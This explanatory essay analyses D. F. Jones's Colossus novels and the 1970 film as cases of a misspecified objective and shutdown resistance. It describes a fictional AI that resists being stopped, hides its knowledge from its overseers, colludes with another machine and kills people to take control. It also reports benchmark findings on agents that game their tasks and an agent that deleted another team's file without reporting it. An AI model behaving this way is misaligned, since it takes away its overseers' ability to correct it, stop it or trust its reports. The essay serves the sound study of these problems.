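# D. F. Jones's Colossus as a story of a misspecified objective and resistance to shutdown

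## What Colossus was built to do and what it does

*Colossus* is a 1966 science fiction novel by the British writer D. F. Jones in which a North American government gives a computer permanent control of its nuclear weapons, and the computer uses them to take over the world. Dennis Feltham Jones (1918–1981, though his publisher Hachette Australia gives his birth year as 1917) was a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War and later lived in Cornwall. *Colossus* was his first novel. Universal Pictures released a film of it in 1970, which most people now know as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Joseph Sargent directed it from a script by James Bridges. Some later readers have described the story with terms from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their makers want. The novel and the film share most of their plot but differ at several points that matter to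 those readings.

### The handover

The novel opens with Charles Forbin, an expert on computers and control systems, telling the President of the United States of North America (the USNA, Jones's future version of the United States) that Project Colossus is complete. The machine sits inside the Rocky Mountains and commands the whole nuclear arsenal. The President is eager to be rid of the burden. Forbin says he doubts the wisdom of giving a machine absolute military power, but the President dismisses this and announces Colossus to the world. His government reasons that a computer has no emotions, thinks logically and is impervious to attack, so the country and the world will be safer with the weapons under its control. The handover is irreversible by design, so nobody can switch Colossus off later.

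*Colossus*, a University of Southern California page about the film, describes a long opening without dialogue in which Forbin himself switches the system on and irrevocably gives it control of the country's missile defences. The film's machine has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Once it is running, the President proudly presents it to the public as the perfect defence system.

### Guardian and the link

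Almost at once, Colossus surprises its designers by reporting that the Soviet Union has a similar system. In the film, it also supplies the coordinates. The CIA director admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. When someone asks Forbin how Colossus worked this out, he can only suggest that it may be better than its builders thought. The Soviets then announce their own defence computer, Guardian.

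Colossus next asks for a direct line to Guardian. In the novel, the request unsettles Forbin, who did not think he had built a machine with this sort of initiative. He agrees anyway, because communicating with the enemy's defence computer still seems to him to be part of defending the USNA. Guardian makes the same request of its own creators, and both governments consent. In the film, the President agrees partly because he hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do.

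The two computers begin with elementary mathematics. The film treats this as comedy at first, showing amused humans watching the machines exchange lines of the multiplication table. The machines soon reach mathematics that nobody present can follow. In the novel they trade new scientific theories faster than either side can monitor them, and in the film they settle on a protocol that no human can read. Neither government can tell whether its machine is giving away military secrets, so the President and the Soviet leader agree to cut the connection.

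Both machines demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas.

The novel and the film differ over the damage. In the novel, each machine refuses to shoot down the incoming missile until the humans restore the link. The leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, the leaders also give in, and Colossus intercepts the missile headed for an American air force base, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The Americans then falsely claim that a test missile veered off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets falsely claim that a meteorite hit the town. In both versions, Colossus lets a nuclear missile fly at the country it was supposed to protect in order to make the humans restore a communications line.

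### The attempts to stop it

Nobody can reach the machine itself, so the resistance targets its weapons. In the novel, Forbin and Academician Kupri, who designed Guardian, plan for technicians in both countries to disable the warheads gradually under cover of routine maintenance. Meanwhile the computers tap the hotline between Moscow and Washington, aim both arsenals at the rest of the world, and keep Forbin under constant watch by camera and microphone. They also order the deaths of Kupri and other Guardian scientists, whom they judge redundant.

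In the film, the equivalent scientist, Kuprin, dies before the plan exists. When Colossus learns that he and Forbin are meeting secretly in Europe, the machines force Soviet agents to kill him by threatening Moscow with a missile. Forbin then proposes the disarming himself. The two governments draw up a three-year programme to replace the detonation triggers with fakes that Colossus should not be able to detect. In both the film and the novel, Forbin and his colleague Cleo Markham pretend to be lovers so they can pass messages, expecting Colossus to grant them privacy in bed.

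The film adds a second attack on Colossus, through its inputs. One programmer suggests overloading the computer with a doctored version of an ordinary test program. They try this during routine maintenance, and it fails. Colossus has the programmers responsible shot outside their workplace, orders their bodies left there for a day before cremation, and names their replacements.

The warhead plan seems to go better for a while after the film's Colossus, now merged with Guardian and speaking in a synthetic voice, tells both governments to retarget their missiles at the countries outside its control. Forbin's group, unaware that Colossus has been watching the work all along, celebrates because retargeting means opening up the missiles, which gives the group a chance to disarm them in much less than three years.

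### World control

In the film, Colossus introduces itself in a worldwide broadcast as the voice of world control and offers humanity a choice between the peace of plenty and "the peace of unburied death". (This is the wording in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, the Turner Classic Movies page on the film; other transcriptions have "unburied dead".) Colossus then reveals that it knows about the fake triggers and detonates two missiles, one in each country, killing thousands, to teach people by experience not to interfere. Afterwards, it sets out plans for an even larger computer on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave.

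These events happen differently in Jones's novel. Colossus announces that it has taken control of the world and orders Forbin to build its successor on the Isle of Wight, again after clearing out the residents. Forbin is arguing with the machine about its plans for improving humanity when news comes of a nuclear explosion at a USNA missile silo. Colossus has caught the saboteurs at work and set off the warhead they were tampering with. As further punishment, it fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, whose people had no part in the sabotage. In the film, Colossus attacks only the missile sites where the sabotage took place.

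Both versions end with a conversation between Forbin and the machine. In the film, Colossus promises a new age in which humanity is free from war but under its absolute rule. It tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion and that he will in time regard Colossus with respect and awe, and then love. Forbin answers "Never!" and the film ends. In the novel, Forbin begs Colossus to kill him after the destruction of Los Angeles, and the machine instead assures him that he and the rest of humanity will one day respect and even love it. He again answers "Never!", but Jones then ends the book by repeating the word as a question, "Never?", which allows that Colossus may be right about him.

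### Defending one nation, or preventing war

Two descriptions of Colossus's task are in circulation. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy*, a reference entry on the novels, describes a computer that reacts automatically to nuclear aggression against the USNA. Such a computer is a deterrent that protects one country. The plot of the novel fits this description fairly well, since Forbin judges the request for a link by whether it is compatible with the defence of the USNA, and decides that it is.

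The other description is much broader and comes from Colossus itself. In the film, it says that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has now done so. RetroZap's *Colossus*, a retrospective on a pop-culture site, and the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons both quote this line, with different wording but the same meaning. In RetroZap's version, Colossus adds that it will not permit war, which it considers wasteful and pointless.

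This line is good evidence of how Colossus interprets its purpose, but weaker evidence of what Forbin's team put into it. Colossus says it at the end of the story, after seizing power, and has an obvious interest in presenting its rule as the completion of the job it was given. The two descriptions could also both be true. Any government that builds a deterrent will say it wants to prevent war, usually meaning a war in which somebody attacks it. The government in Jones's novel expected Colossus to make both the country and the world safer, and saw no conflict between the two.

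Still, how we describe the task changes what sort of story this is. Colossus abandons its task if that task was to defend the USNA, most plainly when it fires on Los Angeles. But if the task was to prevent war anywhere, merging with Guardian and disciplining both governments look like brutal steps towards carrying it out. Writers on the film have taken both views without arguing for them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the machine as developing "ambitions of its own" and ignoring all commands. Strange Horizons describes it as pursuing world peace throughout, an aim that requires absolute power over humanity because humans start wars. The film's dialogue favours the Strange Horizons reading. The novel leaves more room for the encyclopedia's, because its human characters appear to believe they have commissioned a defence system for a single country.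 "Prevent war" is best treated as the purpose Colossus claims in the film, and one its builders might have endorsed without thinking hard about what it would permit.

### The sequels

Jones wrote two more books about Colossus, which cover events that the film does not. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) begins five years after the first novel. The new machine on the Isle of Wight has abolished war and poverty. According to Hachette New Zealand's summary of the book, it has also banned art and abstract creation and put everyone under constant surveillance. The penalty for working against the machine is decapitation. A movement called the Sect worships Colossus as a god, while a secret Fellowship plots to destroy it.

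Forbin now works for the computer as its Director of Staff. He despises the Sect but accepts the regime. Cleo, now his wife, does not accept it and belongs to the Fellowship. She picks up a radio transmission from Mars that offers help in destroying Colossus. She and Edward Blake, who runs the computer's inputs and leads the Fellowship, begin gathering the technical information the senders want. The Sect arrests Cleo, and Colossus sends her to Tahiti as a subject in one of its experiments on human emotion. Forbin changes sides when Blake tells him what is happening to her there. He travels to New York and receives from the Martians a mathematical problem he cannot understand, which Blake feeds into the machine. Colossus starts making verbal errors and grows erratic. Before it breaks down, it tries to warn Forbin about a threat from space that it had been preparing to meet. Blake starts seizing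 power for himself, and the book ends with a radio message telling Forbin that the Martians are coming and that he must not restart Colossus.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive and demand half of the Earth's oxygen as a shield against radiation from the Crab Nebula. Taking it would kill nearly a quarter of the human population. Blake breaks into the mountain in Colorado to revive the original Colossus, hoping it will save humanity. After hearing the facts, Colossus argues that the Martian scheme serves humanity's long-term interest and should go ahead. Later it tells Blake that there may be a solution both sides could accept. Forbin, who is out of contact and does not know this, destroys the Martians' oxygen collector with the guns of a battleship fleet and dies in the attempt. Colossus then negotiates a slower extraction with a smaller collector. In return, humanity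 will move to Mars under Colossus's guidance when the Sun swells and destroys the Earth.

This largely answers the "Never?" of 1966. Forbin came round at least far enough to work for the machine, and millions of others learned to love it, if the Sect's worship counts as love. The first book's sense that nobody can stop Colossus also weakens, though humans get little of the credit. The 1974 method is a poisoned input, much like the one that fails in the 1970 film, and it works because a far greater intelligence on another planet wrote it. Getting rid of Colossus then turns out to be a disaster, which makes it harder to read the first novel as a plain warning. Colossus was guarding the planet, and the people who disabled it were helping the invaders.

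It would be a mistake to read too much of this back into the first novel, because Jones published the sequels eight and eleven years later and took little trouble to make them fit. *Colossus* is set in the 1990s, judging by a remark that the Tunguska explosion of 1908 happened about ninety years earlier, but *The Fall of Colossus* treats the twentieth and twenty-first centuries as the past. Cleo is 35 in the first book and 28 in the second, which is set five years later. In the 1966 novel, Colossus has no Martians to guard against, and the book gives its own reasons for what Colossus does to Los Angeles.

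## Was "prevent war" the wrong objective?

If Forbin's team did tell Colossus to prevent war, the takeover looks like the result of a misspecified objective, one that leaves out or misstates something its designers wanted. The Americans wanted peace, but they also wanted to keep governing themselves, and nobody told the machine that. Keith Roysdon describes the film this way in CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), writing that the two linked computers exist to bring peace to the world and intend to do so by subjugating humanity.

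### What counts as misspecification

A misspecified objective is a fault in the instructions, whereas specification gaming is behavior that meets the letter of a task but defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework to get a reward for good work. Misspecification and gaming often occur together because loose wording leaves room for gaming. But a machine can do just as much damage by carrying out a bad instruction in the most obvious way, without looking for loopholes.

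Gaming is common enough in current AI systems that people measure it. Researchers who test AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) usually call it reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. One test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). These figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

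One case Faisal describes is a little like Colossus. The testers asked an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when they compile software. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. It did free up the space, much as Colossus does end war. The testers can call this cheating because they had decided beforehand what a proper job would look like, which nobody in Jones's story seems to have done for Colossus.

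A machine might turn on its makers for two other reasons. It might start with a good objective and later come to pursue a different one, in which case better wording would not have helped. Or it might want to hurt people. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that many people in the field dislike comparisons with the *Terminator* films because audiences think of Skynet, the computer in those films, as malicious, when the worry is about machines that are amoral. Colossus is arrogant, but malice explains little of what it does. It kills people to enforce its orders or because it considers the victims redundant, and it usually gives a reason.

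### Wiener and the wish fables

The idea of a misspecified objective is older than the novel. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener applied it to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Designers could not train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because gathering enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to train it on a war game with rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, Wiener warned, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

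He also gave a peacetime example. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him. Wiener advised checking carefully that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, place this among the first warnings from scientists about advanced AI. They add that fiction writers such as Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek had recognised the danger earlier.

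Jones may never have seen Wiener's article, but he hardly needed it, because some very old stories are about the same error. AISafety.info lists King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, literal-minded genies and some of the Jewish golem legends. In each, a character gets exactly what he asked for without having thought through the consequences. Wiener used several such stories himself, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener also mentions the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him, but that genie is a poor example of literal-mindedness, because he made his vow before anyone made a wish.

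The fables explain the error well, but Colossus, unlike Midas's gift, can plan. It works out how to reach its goal, watches what the humans are doing about it, and hides what it knows until the time suits it. Midas's gift only turns what he touches to gold, and he discovers the problem at his next meal. The fables are also not evidence of how likely any of this is in reality, and AISafety.info itself advises readers to treat fictional cases as illustrations rather than arguments.

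### The argument, premise by premise

The case for misspecification runs as follows:

1. Colossus's objective is to prevent war.
2. Nothing else counts towards that objective.
3. Total control of humanity prevents war better than anything else Colossus could do.
4. So Colossus takes control.

Writers on the film usually state the first two premises together. The University of Sydney's blog post *Colossus (1970)* (2022) says that the imperative of the machine's code is to prevent war, "PERIOD". Christopher Noessel, a design critic who reviews the technology in science fiction films, gives the fullest version in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* (2019). He writes that Colossus seems to optimise for preventing war alone and to ignore how humans want to be treated. A reader commenting on his article compares Colossus to a "paperclip optimizer", an imaginary AI whose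 only goal is to make paperclips, with "no war" as the goal instead.

Colossus's objective may not have been to prevent war. *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023) describes the narrower task of protecting the United States from foreign enemies. If that was the objective, misspecification doesn't easily explain why Colossus fires a missile at Los Angeles. A machine that follows a badly worded order should at least follow the words, and no wording of "protect this country" covers attacking one of its largest cities. It is a stretch to argue that Colossus sacrifices the city to protect the deterrent from saboteurs, because the deterrent exists to protect the city.

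The merger with Guardian may explain how a national defence computer ends up claiming a mission to the whole world. Critch and Russell point out that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when several AI systems are involved and their makers had different objectives in mind. Colossus and Guardian are an example. Each government built its machine to guard against the other, so the joint machine cannot simply add the two objectives together. What they have in common is that neither country should be attacked, which is close to preventing war in general. Jones does not spell this out.

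The claim that nothing else counts is also doubtful. In the film, Colossus promises humanity plenty as well as peace, and argues that its rule is better than rule by other humans. In the novel, it plans to improve the species. A machine that cared only about preventing war would have no use for any of this except to keep people quiet, but it would promise plenty if it expected contented people to cause less trouble. The promises are therefore weak evidence of what Colossus values. The second novel is stronger evidence, since by then Colossus has abolished poverty as well as war, though Jones wrote it years later.

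The misspecification reading does not require that Colossus care only about preventing war. Colossus could care about peace, prosperity and scientific progress, and its objective would still be seriously incomplete if it gave self-government no weight, or too little.

The word "war" is also ambiguous. Colossus fires missiles and detonates warheads, killing thousands. If any nuclear attack counts as war, Colossus is waging it. But if war means armed conflict between states, a single ruler of the whole world can bomb anyone and call it law enforcement. Colossus seems to rely on this second meaning when it announces that it has attained its objective. The story comes closest to specification gaming here, because the machine satisfies the literal wording of "no war" while doing what people most feared from war. Its makers could have removed this ambiguity by telling it to minimise violent deaths.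 That would not have ruled out the takeover, though, and the machine could still have decided to kill thousands if it expected to save millions.

### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on what the objective leaves out. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year while humans remain in charge and 0.01% a year under Colossus's total control. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, under human rule and 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, under Colossus.

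The table below scores each option by how bad it is, where a nuclear war counts as 1 and a lower total is better. The middle column gives the scores under an objective that counts only war. The last column adds a penalty, *w*, for the loss of self-government.

| Who rules | Counting only war | With a penalty for lost self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| Colossus | 0.005 | 0.005 + *w* |

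If the objective counts only war, Colossus favors taking over by a wide margin. With the penalty, the choice flips when 0.005 + *w* exceeds 0.395, so *w* must be above about 0.39. Colossus therefore leaves humanity alone only if its objective treats losing self-government as more than about 39% as bad as a nuclear war.

People will disagree about that weight. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds in the film the familiar message that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to hand our autonomy to machines. Someone who believes this would set *w* high. CrimeReads points out a brief shot of a boy in the crowd at Colossus's announcement who is wearing a T-shirt with the machine's logo, and he might set *w* close to zero.

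Colossus's forecast of war matters as much as the size of the penalty for taking power. If the yearly risk under human rule is 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of war in 50 years falls to about 4.9%, and a penalty of 0.044 is enough to keep Colossus out of power. A penalty of 0.1 would therefore work if Colossus believed the lower estimate, but not if it believed the higher one. Nobody in the story could check its estimate, because nobody can follow the machines' mathematics.

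The result also depends on what counts as a war. If Colossus can take over only by firing missiles, and those missiles count as a war, then taking over has a war score of at least 1. That is worse than 0.395, so a machine that counts only wars would not take over. If the objective counts deaths instead, a takeover that kills thousands is a small loss compared with a war that might kill hundreds of millions.

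Also, a penalty for lost self-government protects only self-government. The designers would still have to think of everything else they care about, such as privacy or the freedom to make art, both of which Colossus takes away in the second novel.

### Ambition, or justified coercion?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes new ambitions to Colossus, which would mean that its goal changed after its makers switched it on and that the original objective may not be to blame. Its refusal to obey commands is weak evidence of a change, because a machine that ranked preventing war above obedience from the start would also ignore them. Better evidence would be something Colossus wants that peace does not require. Its prediction that Forbin will come to love it might qualify, although being loved would also mean fewer saboteurs. Little else in the film supports the encyclopedia's reading, though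 the Los Angeles episode in the novel does.

Noessel considers the more uncomfortable possibility that the objective was fine and the coercion might be defensible. He points out that we already accept some force for people's own good, as when we snatch a toddler away from a busy road or intervene when addiction makes someone a danger to themselves. He thinks the response to climate change shows that evidence alone often fails to move humanity as a whole. By his figures, war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people over human history, so a machine that reasons in numbers would readily accept a million deaths to prevent another billion.

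Noessel himself replies that humanity stepped back from the brink of nuclear war without a dictator. He credits public education, statesmanship and some fearmongering, along with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. This seriously weakens the defence of coercion, because weighing a million lives against a billion assumes that the only alternative to Colossus is a billion deaths, and history suggests there were others. Noessel also objects that Colossus never tries to persuade anyone. It could have explained its forecasts and shown people the alternatives, but it made demands and killed people when they did not comply.

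The reply is a weaker objection to the premise that total control prevents war best. Noessel admits that we made it "just barely", and a machine whose only aim was to make war as unlikely as possible would try to improve on those odds. Colossus's competence is a weaker point in the premise. As Noessel observes, the film's characters talk about the machine's intelligence far more than the film demonstrates it, and one of its early feats is switching to a backup system when a satellite loses power. Viewers have to assume that Colossus can run the world without making other problems worse.

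### Where the builders went wrong

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) sorts real and fictional AI failures by their consequences, the human intention behind them, how preventable they were, and the stage of a product's life at which the fault arose. It includes the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which it summarises as a story in which an AI imprisons humanity to end conflict. It identifies the same goal in Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands", so Jones was not the first to write about it.

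They label the failure negligent, meaning that nobody foresaw it but somebody could have, and perhaps should have. They also label it intentional, meaning that somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, possibly expecting a milder result. They think it could have been prevented only with great difficulty, and date it to the concept and operation stages.

Scott and Yampolskiy give only a string of codes for the film, without arguing for them, and acknowledge that their judgements of intention and preventability are partly subjective. Oddly, they list mental, emotional, social and cultural consequences but no physical ones, a category that includes loss of life, even though Colossus kills thousands of people.

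The listed stages include concept but not design, which is where a badly worded objective would belong. The concept stage is where people ask whether the project was a good idea in the first place. On that view, a better-worded objective might not have saved anyone, because the mistake was to give a machine permanent control of nuclear weapons at all. In the novel, Forbin says as much to the President before the handover, so "negligent" is too mild a word for a government that heard the warning and went ahead.

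## Why Colossus seizes control and cannot be switched off

Colossus taps a hotline, keeps its designer under guard and orders a bigger computer. Nobody told it to do any of this, and preventing war does not obviously require it. If its objective was to prevent war, it worked out these steps as means to that end. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

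### Means that suit almost any end

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented the idea at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His best-known example is a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he sums up the argument by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess while you are off, you should try to keep people from turning you off. He says his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, although people at his early lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

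The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in a tax return, for example, without any urge to do so, because not doing it causes trouble that interferes with their other goals.

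A machine can resist shutdown without any wish to live. On the invented figures used earlier, stopping Colossus would raise the risk of war over 50 years from 0.5% to 39.5%, which gives it a reason to resist if its objective counts only war. Under the same objective, Colossus would shut itself down if that were the best way to prevent a war. Dodecahedron Books' *The Movie Colossus, the Book Super-intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post comparing the film with a later book by Bostrom, gets this slightly wrong when it calls the machines' alliance logical "if only to ensure its own self-preservation". Colossus does not seem especially attached to itself. It merges with another computer and orders people to build its successor, which makes more sense if it cares about the job. Bostrom similarly thinks that advanced software, which could copy itself or move between machines, could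 care more about keeping its goals than about keeping any particular body.

Noessel's review for Sci-fi Interfaces applies the thesis to the film directly. He finds that Colossus does four things that fit:

- It improves its ability to reason, predict and solve problems.
- It improves its hardware and the technology it can use.
- It gets better at controlling humans, by murdering some of them.
- It aggressively seeks control of resources such as weapons.

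In the film, Forbin reports a new statement about gravitation within hours of the link opening. Colossus has people install cameras and microphones in the missile silos and build it a loudspeaker to its own specification. At first it can launch American missiles but not aim them, but it later orders both countries to retarget their missiles.

Murder is the odd item on Noessel's list, because it is a method and not something most goals require. Bostrom does expect a sufficiently powerful machine to eliminate threats where it can, even if its only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Noessel leaves out survival and preserving one's goals, the two aims that matter most for an off switch. The story gives little evidence about preserving goals, since the characters try to jam or disarm Colossus but never try to rewrite its objective.

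### Two machines

The takeover can also be read as collusion, with the two computers using their private exchange to agree on overruling their makers. In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2007), a humorous series on villainous computers, David Pynadath, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, treats the alliance as Colossus's key strategic move. He notes that the two find a common language in calculus even though Colossus is centralised and Guardian is decentralised.

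The humans lose so quickly because the two machines collude. Neither government can use its own machine against the other's, and each faces missiles that the other country built. It is less clear that the conversation between the machines caused the takeover. Neither the characters nor the audience learn what the machines said, and Colossus had already surprised Forbin by asking for the link, so it may have had a plan before the two were connected.

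Bostrom warns that other powerful agents complicate his thesis in ways nobody fully understands. A rival can make acquiring resources difficult or impossible. Colossus and Guardian solve this problem by merging into what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. According to Dodecahedron Books, this was probably lucky for humanity, because either machine might otherwise have decided that striking first was its best chance of survival.

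A machine has reason to merge with another only if its goal would survive the merger. If Colossus had cared about American victory, it would have had good reason to refuse, since half of the new machine would have come from the enemy. Its willingness to merge is therefore some evidence that it was trying to prevent war in general.

### An objection to the thesis

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts most of Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow models those desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asks which choices they would make rational.

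Gallow's argument depends on the difference between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but trying to get it would take too much time and would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own mind would delay the milk. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Gallow does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and keep more options open later, but thinks these give only weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

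This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict what an unknown machine will do, but much less of one for explaining Colossus, because we think we know its objective and can judge how hard a takeover would be. Taking over the world is a bad plan for most agents because it is difficult and usually fails, but Colossus has nuclear missiles from its first day. Total control also leaves less to chance, and a bias towards choices that do so is one that Gallow accepts.

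However, Gallow's argument does expose a weakness in using the story to illustrate convergence. The thesis is that many different goals lead to the same means, and Colossus has only one goal. That goal also concerns what people do with weapons, so controlling people and weapons is close to the goal itself. A chess computer that seized the same missiles so it could keep playing chess would be a much better example.

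David Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects to a different step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that it is not enough to show that power is useful to AI systems, or even that they will seek some of it. The argument for catastrophe works only if they seek so much that humanity permanently loses control, and care too little about anything else to hold back. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He accepts that simple, hard-coded instructions could be dramatically misspecified, but doubts that advanced systems would need to receive their goals that way. On the usual reading, Colossus did receive its goal that way, so his objection largely does not apply to it.

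### Four kinds of refusal

Shutdown resistance means action by a system that prevents or delays its own shutdown. Much of what happens in the story doesn't fit that definition, so saying that Colossus refuses to let anyone switch it off lumps together several different things.

Colossus has no off switch because its builders chose not to include one, so the lack of a switch is no evidence of what Colossus wants. Any machine, however simple, would be just as hard to stop if it were put inside a mountain with its own reactor and a radioactive moat.

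The missile exchange is a punishment for cutting the link with Guardian. Without the link, both computers still run and keep their weapons, but they lose access to each other, so Colossus is defending a source of information and a potential ally. Noessel points out that the Soviets said they were trying to reconnect Guardian while the missiles were in flight and could not do it in time. Colossus made no allowance for this, and a missile hit the oil complex and killed people there.

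Only part of Colossus's response to sabotage is clearly resistance to shutdown. The attempt to overload it is the closest anyone in the film comes to switching it off. Dodecahedron Books describes the plan as giving the computer so much input that it would be too busy to notice the shutdown. Colossus resists shutdown in the ordinary sense when it defeats this plan, but the programmers are shot only after their attempt has failed, so their deaths do nothing to stop it. The fake missile triggers would have left Colossus running but unable to threaten anyone, which may amount to much the same thing as shutdown for a machine that keeps the peace by threats.

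Colossus also threatens people who have not yet acted against it. Its broadcast includes the line "Obey me and live, or disobey and die", which Pynadath cites as an example of its ability to simplify an argument. He thinks Colossus hardly needed its great intelligence, because one rule would have been enough: if X does not give me Y, then nuke X. Colossus could have exposed the saboteurs much earlier, with fewer deaths, but it lets them think they have beaten it and then detonates the warheads, because a public disaster is a better warning to others.

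### What a corrigible machine would do

The opposite of all this is corrigibility, a system's disposition to let its operators correct, change or stop it, even where its objective gives it a reason not to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four minimum requirements. A corrigible system must:

1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
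2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage;
4. preserve their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

Colossus fails the first requirement, and it fails the second when it hides what it knows about the triggers. The third is hard to apply because its makers installed no safety measures that could break. They had also given up most of their power to correct it before it did anything wrong, which left little to preserve under the fourth. Still, Colossus shows no sign of planning a successor that people can control.

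Soares and colleagues show why it would be hard for Forbin to fix this by rewarding Colossus for shutting down. Suppose a machine expects to score 80 points if it carries on working. If shutting down on command scores 50, it has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If shutting down scores 90, it has a reason to get them to press the button, and it might do something terrible to make them. The designers have to make the two scores equal, and even then the machine is only indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

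They also advise against adding penalties for deception, because a machine that still gains by deceiving people will look for a method the penalty does not cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. It would be better to build a machine with no reason to resist, but they admitted they did not know how.

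### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine would let them. A robot considering an action can go ahead without permission, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

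Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to its action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance to its being worth −20, and the human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the human decide is best for the robot, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. The off switch is therefore useful to the robot as a source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position never loses by deferring to a rational human, and gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

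If the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, for good and bad actions alike, deferring is still worth 4.6. With these figures, deferring remains the best choice until the error rate reaches about 43%.

If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it goes ahead or defers to a human who never errs, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 9 on average, and the robot does better to disable the switch. Colossus is in this position because it never seems to doubt its objective and has a low opinion of human judgement.

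A machine should sometimes ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off button. Colossus treats all of humanity as being as unfit as that toddler to control an off switch.

Colossus also lacks the wish to do what is best for the human, which the model takes for granted. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to stop should change the mind of a machine that cares about human preferences, because the request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong and because ignoring it would go against what people want. His dog, for example, would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. When two governments that are normally enemies agree to cut the link, that ought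 to be strong evidence that something is wrong, but Colossus treats the cut as a fault for them to repair.

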